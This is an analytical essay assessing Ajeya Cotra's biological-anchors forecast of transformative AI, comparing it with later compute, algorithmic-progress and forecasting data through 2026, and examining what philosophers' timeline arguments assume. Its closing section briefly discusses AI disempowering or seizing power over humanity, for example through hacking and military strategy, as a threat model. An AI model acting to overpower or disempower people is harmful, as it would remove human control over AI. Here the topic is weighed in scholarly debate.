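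Yudkowsky thinks step 2 is probably false. In 2021 he mostly expected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky didn't expect the exact GPT design to be enough either, but he thought something "not too far off" was a strong contender, given decades to improve it. Later models went well beyond GPT-3. The best of them also depend on reinforcement learning, so they support Karnofsky's broader claim but don't test Yudkowsky's narrower one.

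Astral Codex Ten uses an imaginary Victorian scientist to show what goes wrong if step 2 fails. He wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. He notices that the moon travels through space and takes it to be 350 kilometers across, about a tenth of its real diameter. The longest ship in 1858 is about 200 meters long, and ship lengths double every 18 years, so ships would be as big as the moon in 2052. This doesn't tell him when ships will travel through space, because making a ship bigger doesn't bring it any closer to flying.

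Computation is different because enough of it can replace understanding. A programmer with unlimited compute could find perfect Go moves by checking every possible game, or rerun evolution until something intelligent appeared. So a route to machine intelligence exists in principle, and better methods reduce the compute it needs. The remaining question is whether anyone will be able to afford enough compute for a working method this century.

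Yudkowsky uses imaginary opponents to raise a tension in his own argument. He says that the estimate is worthless, but also that it puts AGI too late. If brute force would work, the estimate is informative as an upper bound, but if brute force might fail, AGI could come later than Cotra's date. Yudkowsky concedes "some justice" to this objection and separates the two claims, saying that we can learn very little from the anchors and that he expects AGI sooner for other reasons.

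### What can each anchor bound?

The anchors depend on different conditions:

| Anchor | Does it give an upper bound on compute? |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | Not without Cotra's upward adjustment, because a newborn's brain already contains the results of evolution |
| Short and medium horizon | Yes, if a brain-sized network can learn everything it needs from fairly quick feedback |
| Genome | Yes, if someone discovers how to build a very compact design |
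| Long horizon | Yes, if a network somewhat larger than a brain can learn any skill it needs, given enough long trials |
| Evolution | Yes, if the total includes all of evolution's costs and engineers can search as well as evolution did |

Each biological anchor suggests that some amount of compute would be enough under certain conditions, but none shows that less would fail. Cotra bases her floor of 10²³ FLOP on what companies could already afford, rather than on biology.

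In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), Karnofsky contrasts Cotra's model with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature. Her model leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter, such as training data. He doesn't even expect anyone to build transformative AI in one giant run of trial and error. He thinks narrow systems will spread through the economy and gradually take on broader work. He still uses the model to judge which probabilities are defensible:

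| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathize with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10 percent | 10 to 50 percent |
| 2060 | 50 percent | 25 to 75 percent |
| 2100 | About 67 percent | 33 to 90 percent |

Karnofsky would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2060. On most topics he would take that to mean a probability of 60 to 65 percent, but here he lowers it to 50 because he thinks the burden of proof is on people who predict something so dramatic. As upper bounds on the compute AI needs, the anchors support only the lower ends of his ranges, because they give no reason to doubt that AI could need much less.

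A philosopher can use an upper bound on the compute required to argue for a minimum probability by a deadline. Cotra gives an 80 percent chance that the compute in her long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough. In her model, better methods reduce that anchor's median to about 10³⁴ FLOP by 2100, when developers can afford about 2 × 10³⁶. Suppose someone accepts the 80 percent, is 70 percent confident in the projections of prices, spending and methods, and treats the two as independent. The chance that developers can afford a sufficient training run by 2100 is then at least roughly 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 percent. This argument avoids most choices about how to weight the anchors. It suits Dung's deadline of 2100 better than Carlsmith's deadline of 2070, because by the same calculation developers can afford about 200 times the median requirement in 2100 but only about ten times in 2070.

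The bound can't support a claim that AI will probably arrive *around* 2050, or that people have until then to prepare.

### Does it matter that evolution was mostly worms?

Nearly all the computation in Cotra's evolution anchor takes place in animals about as complex as nematodes. One could object that the total is meaningless because a worm's nervous activity has no bearing on how humans became intelligent. This is partly right, since most of the worms alive at any time were not our ancestors, and many belonged to lineages that had split from ours long before. But our own ancestors were also tiny for much of the period.

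Including irrelevant computation only makes the total too high, which is acceptable for an upper bound. If a millionth of the computation mattered, the requirement would fall from 10⁴¹ to 10³⁵ FLOP, which developers could afford by about 2050 in Cotra's model. Astral Codex Ten accepts 10⁴¹ as an "extreme upper bound", but doubts that the computation in the brains of Australia's marsupials was needed to produce human intelligence.

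But Cotra also gives the evolution anchor a 10 percent chance of being the best guide to the *smallest* amount of compute that would be enough. Counting irrelevant computation is an error when estimating that minimum, and it makes her forecast later than it should be.

This total fails as an upper bound because it leaves out the compute needed to simulate the physical world in which animals evolved. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects estimates of how much that would add. The lowest leaves the total at 10⁴¹ FLOP. Ege Erdil's estimate for the whole Earth, based on thermodynamics, raises it to 10⁴⁵, and simulating the Earth molecule by molecule raises it to 10⁶⁰.

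Erdil also points to a selection effect. Evolution produced intelligence on Earth, but if it hadn't, nobody would be here to ask. Perhaps most planets with similar animals never produce anything intelligent. If only one attempt in a million succeeds, an engineer rerunning evolution should expect to need a million times as much computation, or 10⁴⁷ FLOP. However, an engineer might need less by rewarding intelligence directly. Marius Hobbhahn considers evolutionary search so inefficient that he would cut the anchor's weight to 3 percent.

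The omissions are serious because the bound leaves little margin for them. In Cotra's model, developers in 2100 can afford only about twice the evolution anchor's median. If the starting total were 10⁴⁵ FLOP, they would fall short by a factor of about 5,000. Karnofsky says people will be able to afford as many computations as all animals in history performed, but that count leaves out the animals' surroundings. Engineers could probably use a much simpler world, but they would then be assuming that it keeps whatever made evolution work, rather than repeating a process known to have worked.

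### Is the answer just Moore's law?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and people often use the name loosely for the falling price of computation. Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, objected that Cotra's model is an elaborate wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law will continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, developers will be able to afford as much of it as any anchor requires, even an absurd one.

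If the price of computation does not improve after 2020, the model estimates a 34 percent chance of transformative AI by 2100. A roughly thousandfold improvement raises the chance to 52 percent, and the roughly ten-million-fold improvement that Cotra assumes raises it to 78 percent. Cheaper computation therefore accounts for 44 of the 78 percentage points, and larger budgets and better methods account for the rest. The objection thus applies to a little more than half of the model's estimate for 2100.

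Scott Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten in 2026 that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor will hit the Earth first, and that given those assumptions, the model usefully calculates when AI will be affordable. This comparison is too generous, because a devastating meteor this century is very unlikely, while many experts expect progress in chips to slow down. The assumption that it won't slow down accounts for more than half the model's result, so it needs its own defense.

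Alexander's other reply is stronger. He thinks AGI is now on track to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, in which case the price of chips in 2080 doesn't matter. That helps authors who expect AGI soon, but not Dung, who wants an argument that still works if progress is slow. Alexander also credits Nostalgebraist with seeing that such a complicated model could depend on one or two uncertain inputs, including Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress.

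### What does averaging the anchors achieve?

Cotra uses several anchors because, as Epoch AI explains, there is no single obvious answer to how much compute "trained" the human brain. Combining them may make the forecast more reliable, but only if each is roughly right. The same is true of Fermi estimates, which multiply several rough guesses and are often surprisingly accurate. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, the typical error in the product is only a factor of about 4.7 (2 to the power √5), because some of the errors cancel out. But if one guess is wrong by a factor of a million, the errors in the other four are too small to cancel it out.

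Cotra's anchors are rival hypotheses, not repeated measurements of one quantity, so their errors don't cancel in this way. Weighting them by probability is still a legitimate way to represent uncertainty, as when a doctor gives one illness a 60 percent chance and another 40 percent. But the doctor knows that both illnesses exist and has records of earlier patients to draw on. Cotra has no record of cases in which a biological quantity correctly predicted how much compute an AI would need.

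The anchors also share a source of error. All except the evolution anchor use Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's processing speed. If the true figure is a thousand times higher, the genome anchor rises a thousandfold. The three anchors based on brain-sized networks rise about 250,000-fold (1,000 to the power 1.8), because in Cotra's formula a faster model also has more parameters and needs more data. Even the evolution anchor depends on the related assumption that one can estimate a worm's computation by counting its synapses. If counting synapses is the wrong approach, all six anchors are wrong, and spreading weight across them does not correct the error.

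Alexander defends the mixture by pointing out that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the forecast. This shows that Cotra's median date doesn't depend on the worms, but not that the remaining anchor is any good. Suppose a hiker guesses that a hill is about 3 kilometers away, and two friends guess 10 meters and 1,000 kilometers. The friends' guesses cancel almost exactly on a logarithmic scale, but that gives the hiker no reason to trust the 3-kilometer guess.

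We shouldn't be impressed that four of the six anchors give dates within about twenty years of 2050, because compute grows so fast that even very different requirements lead to similar dates. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* calls her work the most useful on the subject so far, but expresses doubt that a distribution covering more than 20 orders of magnitude should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much.

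Yudkowsky suspects a less flattering reason for the agreement, citing the writer Charles Platt's joke that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years in the future. Karnofsky denies that past forecasts fit this pattern closely. Matthew Barnett checked a collection of them and found a poor fit until he removed every prediction later than 2100. The median of the remaining forecasts was 25 years ahead. Karnofsky adds that "a few decades" may have been a good answer for the past few decades. If so, Cotra's agreement with earlier forecasters doesn't count against her, but it doesn't independently support the anchors either.

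## How has the 2020 forecast fared?

Cotra's median date for transformative AI is 2050, so nobody can check it yet. But she also used her model to forecast how quickly budgets would grow, chip prices would fall and training methods would improve, and we now have about six years of data on these. She was close on budgets and prices. Training methods improved much faster than she expected, and people disagree about whether she got one number wrong in a good model or the whole approach was mistaken.

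### Forecast and outcome

The table compares the yearly growth rates implied by Cotra's assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements. She expected spending on the largest training run to rise quickly from roughly $3 million, which is what GPT-3 would have cost at her prices, to $1 billion in 2025, and more slowly after that.

| Growth per year | Cotra, 2020 to 2025 | Cotra, after 2025 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
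| Spending on the largest run | 3.2-fold | 1.4-fold | 3.5-fold |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Length of a run | Not modeled | Not modeled | 1.5-fold (already part of spending) |
| Physical training compute | 4.2-fold | 1.9-fold | 5-fold |
| Gain from better methods | 1.2- to 1.4-fold | 1.2- to 1.4-fold | About 3-fold |

Cotra projected a training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 2025. Grok 4 had the largest known run that year, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. No larger run was known by July 2026, so physical compute is not yet far above her projection.

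Her forecast for methods was much less accurate. Threefold progress a year compounds to a 243-fold gain over five years, whereas her rates imply a three- to sixfold gain. By 2025, the largest run therefore used roughly 40 to 90 times as much effective compute as her model implied.

Alexander reaches a similar conclusion in Astral Codex Ten, where he assesses Cotra's model together with a 2023 successor by Tom Davidson. He reports that the two forecasters expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Physical compute alone grew 3.6-fold a year, and methods improved threefold a year when the forecasters had expected 1.3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, their underestimate of methods accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall. Over five years, the difference between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold annual growth compounds to a factor of about 230.

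### Davidson's model and Crox's report card

Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) adds a feedback loop to Cotra's approach, in which AI that can do some of the work of designing chips and algorithms speeds up progress before AGI arrives. Davidson's best guess is that training AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he used Cotra's method to set the requirement for AGI itself. His figure was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 methods. Alexander says adding the feedback loop moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

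In *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), John Crox put newer data into the interactive version of Davidson's model, which had originally given a date of about 2040 for AI able to automate the whole economy. He estimated that effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, while the interactive model had assumed about 2.5-fold. He also lowered the requirement for AGI:

| Change to the model | Date of full automation |
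|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and methods | Late 2034 |
| Requirement cut from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox then built scenarios that allow for slower growth as money and power run short. His dates range from 2026 in the aggressive scenario to 2035 in the conservative one, with a mean of 2030. Alexander cites the 2030 date as the result of putting Epoch AI's numbers into the model, but those numbers alone bring the date forward only to late 2034, and the rest of the change comes from the lower requirement.

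To get that requirement, Crox started with the AI of late 2024. He guessed it could automate about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research and estimated its effective compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP. In Davidson's model, going from 1 percent automation to 100 percent takes six orders of magnitude, so Crox calculated that full automation would need about 2 × 10³² FLOP. He admits the 2.5 percent is "hard to ground empirically".

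Biology has a smaller role in this calculation. The brain's computation no longer sets the requirement, though Davidson considered how animals' behavior changes with brain size when he estimated the six orders of magnitude. Crox's result can't show that Cotra's anchors were sound, because he got an earlier date partly by replacing them.

Crox's central scenario has already proved too slow in one respect. He expected AI to give human researchers substantial but not decisive help in 2026 and 2027, and the overall pace of progress to barely increase. But *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

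### Where the low figure came from

Cotra relied most on a study by Hernandez and Brown, who rebuilt six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best-known classifier of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Other evidence seemed to agree. Between 1996 and 2017, the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimization problems on fixed hardware halved about every 13 months. Christiano thought an older study of six fields implied halving times of 13 to 36 months.

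Cotra then assumed slower progress than the classifier study had found, partly because a transformative model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She expected many readers to change her figure. Her caution explains only about a third of the error on a logarithmic scale, so her estimate would still have been far too low if she had used the 1.7-fold rate unchanged.

The larger problem was the choice of task. By 2019, AlexNet's performance was an easy target, and researchers had already found most of the big savings. Alexander notes that later research found progress rates differed tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Cotra needed the rate for the hardest task, training a model better than any that existed.

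### How fast do methods improve?

The usual estimate of a threefold gain per year comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who used data from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at the initial stage of training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, also counts refinements made after initial training. It finds that the compute needed to match an existing model fell much faster, by 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. Over two years, a threefold annual gain compounds to ninefold, and a 60-fold annual gain to 3,600-fold.

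The higher figure is probably an overestimate. A critic of the analysis points out that developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and that test questions leak into training data. Newer models also do more reasoning when they answer, so some of the apparent reduction in training compute may be a shift to inference compute.

The term "algorithmic progress" is misleading because it also covers gains from better training data, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. A company that pays experts to write good training examples can reduce the compute it needs without inventing any algorithm.

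A method may also save a larger proportion of compute at some scales than at others. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that halves the compute needed for a run of about 10¹⁵ FLOP but cuts it a thousandfold at 10²⁵. Researchers who tested it only on small models would think it a minor improvement. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that most of the innovations it tested help about equally at all scales, but that these together save less than a factor of ten. When the researchers extrapolate to the largest models of 2025, these innovations account for less than a tenth of the total gain.

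DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, seems to fit this pattern. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the innovations that gave DeepSeek the largest gains work best at large scale.

If most gains depend on scale, Cotra's low rate may have been about right for small classifiers and wrong for large language models. But replacing her rate with a threefold one would also be a mistake, at least for long-range forecasts, because her model treats compute and methods as separate trends. It therefore leaves out the possibility that methods will improve more slowly once training runs stop growing. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, still considers such a slowdown possible, although he takes METR's finding of no foreseeable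 bottlenecks as evidence against it.

### Have training runs reached the lifetime anchor?

Whether Grok 4's training compute exceeded the anchor depends on which version of the anchor one uses. Cotra estimates that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP while the person grows up, and Grok 4's training took 500 times that. Her allowance for the inefficiency of machine learning raises the figure to 10²⁷, about twice Grok 4's compute. The anchor's final median is 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 methods. If methods improved threefold a year, Grok 4's run was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods, more than ten times the median. Even with Cotra's 100-fold limit on the total gain for this anchor, it was equivalent to 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, five times the median.

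So developers have probably reached the lifetime anchor, and no transformative AI has followed. This is evidence against the anchor, but it hardly affects the overall forecast, because Cotra gave the anchor a weight of only 5 percent. Suppose the anchor implied a 70 percent chance that a run like Grok 4's would be enough, while the alternatives implied almost no chance. The absence of transformative AI would then reduce the anchor's weight to just under 2 percent. A defender could also say that the compute was sufficient but that developers lacked the right data or training tasks.

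The short-horizon anchor, at 10³¹ FLOP, is still about 80 times Grok 4's effective compute. Alexander thinks METR's results have already ruled it out, because models can do tasks that take people hours and still aren't AGI. But METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks a model can complete, whereas Cotra's effective horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has improved the model. A model can learn from feedback that arrives within seconds and then complete a task that takes a person all day.

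Language models learn a lot by predicting the next token, which gives immediate feedback. Their success on long tasks therefore suggests that training may not need feedback over months or years. If anything, this success makes Cotra's lower anchors more plausible.

### Cotra's later views

In *Two-Year Update on My Personal AI Timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040 and gave a 35 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036. She now used a more specific and somewhat lower bar for transformative AI. She had also come to think that developers might not need to train models specifically to be good at learning, which made short horizons more plausible. She said she had changed her mind mostly by thinking and talking to people, not because of events.

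Cotra's recent forecasts mostly concern the automation of AI research. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of the year. She defined full automation as the point at which a company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by only a quarter. In March, she still thought 10 percent was about right, and considered full automation much more likely within three to five years. She added that she could no longer see "any solid trend" that ruled it out for 2026.

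By November she was more alarmed. Under Anthropic's safety policy, progress counts as "dramatically accelerated" if AI has plausibly doubled its pace compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, though she doesn't present this as her median forecast.

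Others have also moved their forecasts earlier. In the same month, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. A company would then prefer its AI researchers working without humans to the world's best human team working without AI. Davidson also now expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did before.

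AI can already do a great deal of this work. OpenAI (2026) estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Leading models often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. According to Cotra, by March agents working from very precise specifications had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, though the results weren't perfect. But OpenAI's agents succeeded only a quarter of the time at writing the code that serves its models to users, and the world economy is growing far more slowly than 20 percent a year.

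Like Cotra, most forecasters underestimated AI progress. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September.

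Cotra's 2020 forecast also compares well with other early forecasts. Sarma and colleagues report that the median AI researcher in a large 2022 survey gave 2060 as the date for machines that outperform people at every task. A year later, the median date was 2047.

### One wrong number or a wrong method?

Alexander thinks Cotra's method was sound. AI did improve mainly through larger amounts of effective compute, and progress was smooth enough to measure. He argues that correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress would have brought her forecast "very close" to the dates that now seem likely.

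A rough calculation with Cotra's central settings suggests that faster improvement in methods would bring her forecast much closer only if the total gain could exceed her limit of 1,000-fold. With those settings, developers can first afford the median requirement of the medium-horizon anchor, the one with the most weight, in about 2044. If methods improve threefold a year from 2020 but the limit holds, that date moves by less than a year, because methods reach the limit sooner but developers still have to wait for cheaper chips and larger budgets. Without the limit, the date moves to about 2032, but only if methods improve roughly 500,000-fold in 12 years.

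Her limits do look too low. Threefold progress each year for six years gives a gain of about 730-fold, well above the 100-fold she allowed for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. But that doesn't show that a 500,000-fold gain is possible. Alexander's correction therefore needs a second assumption, that methods can improve that much, and the evidence for it is much weaker.

David Schneider-Joseph found another problem, which Alexander passed on in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra estimated that the machine learning of 2020 was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain. She based this partly on comparisons of kidneys with dialysis machines and leaves with solar panels. Most of these comparisons would have given a similar answer in 2000 or 2040, so they don't measure how good the methods of 2020 were. At threefold a year, methods improve more than a billionfold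 in 20 years, so it matters a great deal which year's methods the estimate describes.

Critics of the whole approach reply that Yudkowsky was closer to the truth. They argue that people who don't understand how intelligence works can't get a useful number by averaging their guesses about it. They also think reasoning models are the kind of change he said would upset the forecast. Each earlier GPT model used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 used less than ten times as much as GPT-4 and was still much better.

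Alexander answers that reasoning models changed something Cotra wasn't measuring, and that the change was too small to matter on a scale of many orders of magnitude. This is hard to settle from the record, because once a new technique works, researchers can usually express its benefit as a multiple of compute and count it as algorithmic progress. A high measured rate could therefore reflect either steady improvement or a series of surprises.

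Yudkowsky deserves credit for saying that 2050 was too late. Alexander accepts his reasoning that either deep learning would succeed early or researchers would look for something better. But Yudkowsky gave no date, so his forecast was much easier to get right than Cotra's. He also mostly expected GPT models to stall not far beyond GPT-3, and they didn't.

Some readers suspect that Cotra chose her inputs, perhaps without realizing it, to produce a date that sounded reasonable. Alexander doubts this, because she had hardly any other studies of algorithmic progress to choose from. One skeptic replied that she reached an earlier date in her 2022 update by changing several other assumptions, so she did have room to adjust the result. The update shows that she could have reached a different date in 2020, but it doesn't show why she chose the assumptions she did.

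A third group denies that the forecast has failed. Cotra predicted AI that could raise economic growth to 20 to 30 percent a year, and one defender of her date still gives a median of about 2045 for such AI. Alexander treats her forecast as one about AGI and calls it twenty years too late, but AGI hasn't arrived either, so he is comparing her forecast with newer forecasts.

The defender is right that 2050 remains possible. But if a sufficiently powerful model appears in the next few years, slow adoption won't be a defense of the forecast. Cotra defines transformative AI by the growth it would cause if people used it everywhere it was profitable, so a model could qualify before the economy had changed much. Her model gave only about an 8 percent chance that developers could afford such a model by 2030. Its arrival by then would be strong evidence against her probabilities, though not proof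 that they were wrong.

### Which assumption is to blame?

In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), the French physicist Pierre Duhem explained why such disputes are hard to resolve. Scientists need several assumptions to derive a prediction, so when it fails, they can conclude only that at least one of the assumptions is false. In the 1840s, Uranus wasn't moving as Newton's theory seemed to predict. Astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and they soon found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, they looked for another unknown planet, which they called Vulcan. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's explained the orbit.

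Cotra's date likewise depends on assumptions about spending, prices, methods, the brain, the efficiency of machine learning and the kind of feedback training requires. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, Alexander can attribute the forecast's error to the rate of algorithmic progress and Cotra's critics can attribute it to the anchors, since the early arrival would fit both explanations.

Researchers can test some of the assumptions separately, as they have done with spending and prices, but they can't test the compute requirement because nobody has trained a transformative model. Sarma and colleagues note that Cotra's and Davidson's models assume a link between the brain's computation and AGI without demonstrating it, and that no independent researchers have systematically replicated either model.

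Even a successful training run might not settle which anchor was right, because the answer depends on how fast methods have improved. Suppose that in 2030 a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about the largest that Epoch AI thought feasible by then, produces transformative AI. If methods have improved threefold a year since 2020, the run would be equivalent to about 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 methods, close to the medium-horizon anchor. If they have improved 1.7-fold a year, as in the classifier study, it would be equivalent to about 4 × 10³¹ FLOP, much closer to the short-horizon anchor.

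## What else must be true for a philosopher's argument to work?

A philosopher who cites a compute forecast also takes on the assumptions behind it, even if the argument never mentions them. The record of past training runs supports a claim about AI in 2070 or 2100 only if all of these hold:

1. The growth in affordable compute continues for long enough.
2. Compute is the main thing holding AI back.
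3. The amount of compute needed lies within the range the author supposes.
4. With that much compute, training can find the right system.
5. Developers can get the data and training environments they need.
6. The AI in the forecast is the kind of AI that the argument is about.
7. Developers build what they can afford to build.

In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra warned that many of the inputs to her work "aren't pinned down well". In his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky distinguishes her compute estimates from a forecast that takes everything into account. An author who quotes only her date leaves out this distinction.

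Dung, MacAskill, and MacAskill with Moorhouse rely on these assumptions in different ways:

| Assumption | Dung | MacAskill in 2022 | MacAskill and Moorhouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues | Yes, though it can be slow | Yes, at Cotra's rates | Yes, for roughly another 10,000-fold |
| Compute is the main bottleneck | Yes, in his main argument | Yes, from Cotra | Partly, since they also count on better methods |
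| Requirement is within range | Yes, but with no figure | Yes, from Cotra's anchors | Yes, at about a million times more effective compute |
| Training can find the system | Yes, and he argues for it | Yes, from Cotra | Yes, citing benchmarks |
| Data and environments suffice | Yes, as part of scaling | Yes, from Cotra | Partly, since they list scarce data as a limit |
| It is the right kind of AI | AGI must be able to disempower humanity | Transformative AI must bring AGI or value lock-in | High test scores must carry over to real research |
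| Developers build it | Yes, as a separate premise | Yes, from Cotra | Yes, if nobody agrees to slow down |

### From compute to a working system

A reviewer of *Draft report on AI timelines* argues that Cotra's model isn't refuted if data, not compute, is holding AI back. A skeptic who thinks so can enter a much higher training requirement and replace Cotra's rate of progress in methods with a guess about how quickly people will gather better data. The reviewer is right, but the more the forecast date depends on that guess, the less the record of compute growth supports it. That record is long, and we have no comparable record of progress in collecting the data that would teach a machine to run a laboratory.

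Karnofsky has a better reply, which is that if compute becomes plentiful and something else is in the way, companies will have powerful incentives, and several decades, to remove the obstacle. This is plausible for 2100, though incentives and time don't guarantee success. Governments have wanted commercial fusion power since the 1950s and still don't have it. Karnofsky is more cautious about 2036, because 15 years might not be enough to assemble the right data and training environments.

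Cotra's own numbers suggest that data could be a major obstacle. In her medium-horizon case, a transformative model learns from about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, each containing around nine hours of human-equivalent experience, or roughly 660 billion years in total. According to the notes to What We Owe The Future, all the people in history have lived about 3.7 trillion years between them, so the model would need almost a fifth as much experience as all of humanity has had. Even if better methods cut this a thousandfold, it would still need 660 million years. Developers could run many simulated tasks at once and at high speed, but they would first have to create tasks that teach the right things. Cotra's formula includes the cost of running the model through all this experience, but not of creating it.

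Training also has to find the right system. Even if a network is large enough to have a great scientist's abilities, training might never find the parameters that produce them. People who expect this often say that AI only recognizes patterns and doesn't truly understand anything. Karnofsky suspects that true understanding may just be very good pattern recognition, and he complains that these critics haven't defined true understanding well enough to predict which tasks AI will fail at. He also points out that their objection only works if AI needs a breakthrough that researchers can't make in the coming decades.

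Dung likewise claims only that AGI needs no fundamental new idea, not that today's exact algorithms are enough. An author who predicts transformative AI by a distant date can therefore rely on the fairly modest claim that researchers will find a workable training method sometime this century.

### Are ten orders of magnitude enough?

Dung cites Cotra's projection that compute will grow by ten orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2100, but he doesn't say how much AGI needs. The largest training runs of 2025 used a few times 10²⁶ FLOP. Rounding down, the projection gives

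10²⁶ FLOP × 10¹⁰ = 10³⁶ FLOP.

This is more than the median requirement with 2020 methods for the lifetime, short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon anchors, to which Cotra gives a combined weight of 65 percent. It is less than the long-horizon median, which is 10³⁷ FLOP in Epoch AI's summary and 10³⁸ in Cotra's report, and it is a hundred-thousandth of the evolution median. Cotra also gives 10 percent weight to the possibility that AI needs more compute than any anchor suggests.

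Better methods would improve these odds. With the largest gains Cotra allows, the long-horizon median falls to 10³⁴ FLOP or less and the evolution median to 10³⁶. Dung could add these gains to the projected ten orders of magnitude. He describes the projection as including progress in software, but in Cotra's model the ten orders of magnitude come only from cheaper chips and larger budgets.

To conclude that 10³⁶ FLOP is enough, Dung needs a further premise about how much computation transformative AI requires. He could borrow Cotra's anchors, which would give him a probability of about 78 percent by 2100. But his argument would then depend on the comparison with the brain, which it currently avoids.

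Alternatively, he could quantify his claim that GPT-4 was much further ahead of GPT-1 than it was behind human-level reasoning. GPT-4 used roughly a million times (six orders of magnitude) as much training compute as GPT-1, and 10³⁶ FLOP is almost eleven orders of magnitude more than GPT-4 used. Even if the remaining gap in reasoning were as large as the one already crossed, each tenfold increase in compute would need to bring only about 56 percent as much progress as before (6 ÷ 10.7) to close it.

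How comfortable that margin is depends on how quickly the returns shrink. Suppose each of the past six tenfold increases brought one unit of progress, and each future one brings a fifth less than the one before. The next eleven increases would then bring only about 3.7 units (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 and so on). That would be enough if the remaining gap were half as large as the old one, but not if it were two-thirds as large. Even unlimited compute would bring only four units. Dung would therefore have to defend the claims that the remaining gap is small and that returns won't shrink too fast, and show that "units of progress" measure something real.

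### Is it the same AI?

Cotra forecasts a model that could make the economy grow ten times faster. The philosophers worry about other things, so they must show that such a model is the kind of AI they have in mind or would soon lead to it.

MacAskill treats transformative AI and AGI as roughly interchangeable. This is easier to accept given another note in What We Owe The Future, where he says that value lock-in doesn't require a single AGI and could result from many AI systems acting together, or from AI that still can't handle physical objects well. But faster growth alone doesn't lock in values. People's values kept changing even as the Industrial Revolution greatly increased growth. Treating the two terms as interchangeable is fairly safe if the transformative model can do most AI research, because AGI would then probably follow quickly. It is much less safe if growth comes from thousands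 of specialized systems owned by competing companies.

Dung's argument requires AI that would succeed if it tried to disempower humanity. Economic growth is a poor guide to whether AI has that ability. A system that excelled at hacking and military strategy might be able to seize power without contributing much to the economy. Growth could also come largely from a system that automated chemistry and accounting but might be unable to carry out a long plan against opposition. Dung expects AI's ability to act independently to improve along with its planning and reasoning. If it doesn't, he thinks people will have reasons to build independent agents on purpose.

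Whether an AI could overpower humanity also depends on how well people can defend themselves. An AGI that could overpower the world of 2026 might fail in 2060 if equally capable AI systems protected people. Dung considers this possibility but thinks it requires several optimistic assumptions, including that the first developer of such AI is responsible and that aligning it is relatively easy. His inference from AGI to human disempowerment is strongest if AGI is better than people at nearly everything, runs in huge numbers, and faces no comparable AI defending people.

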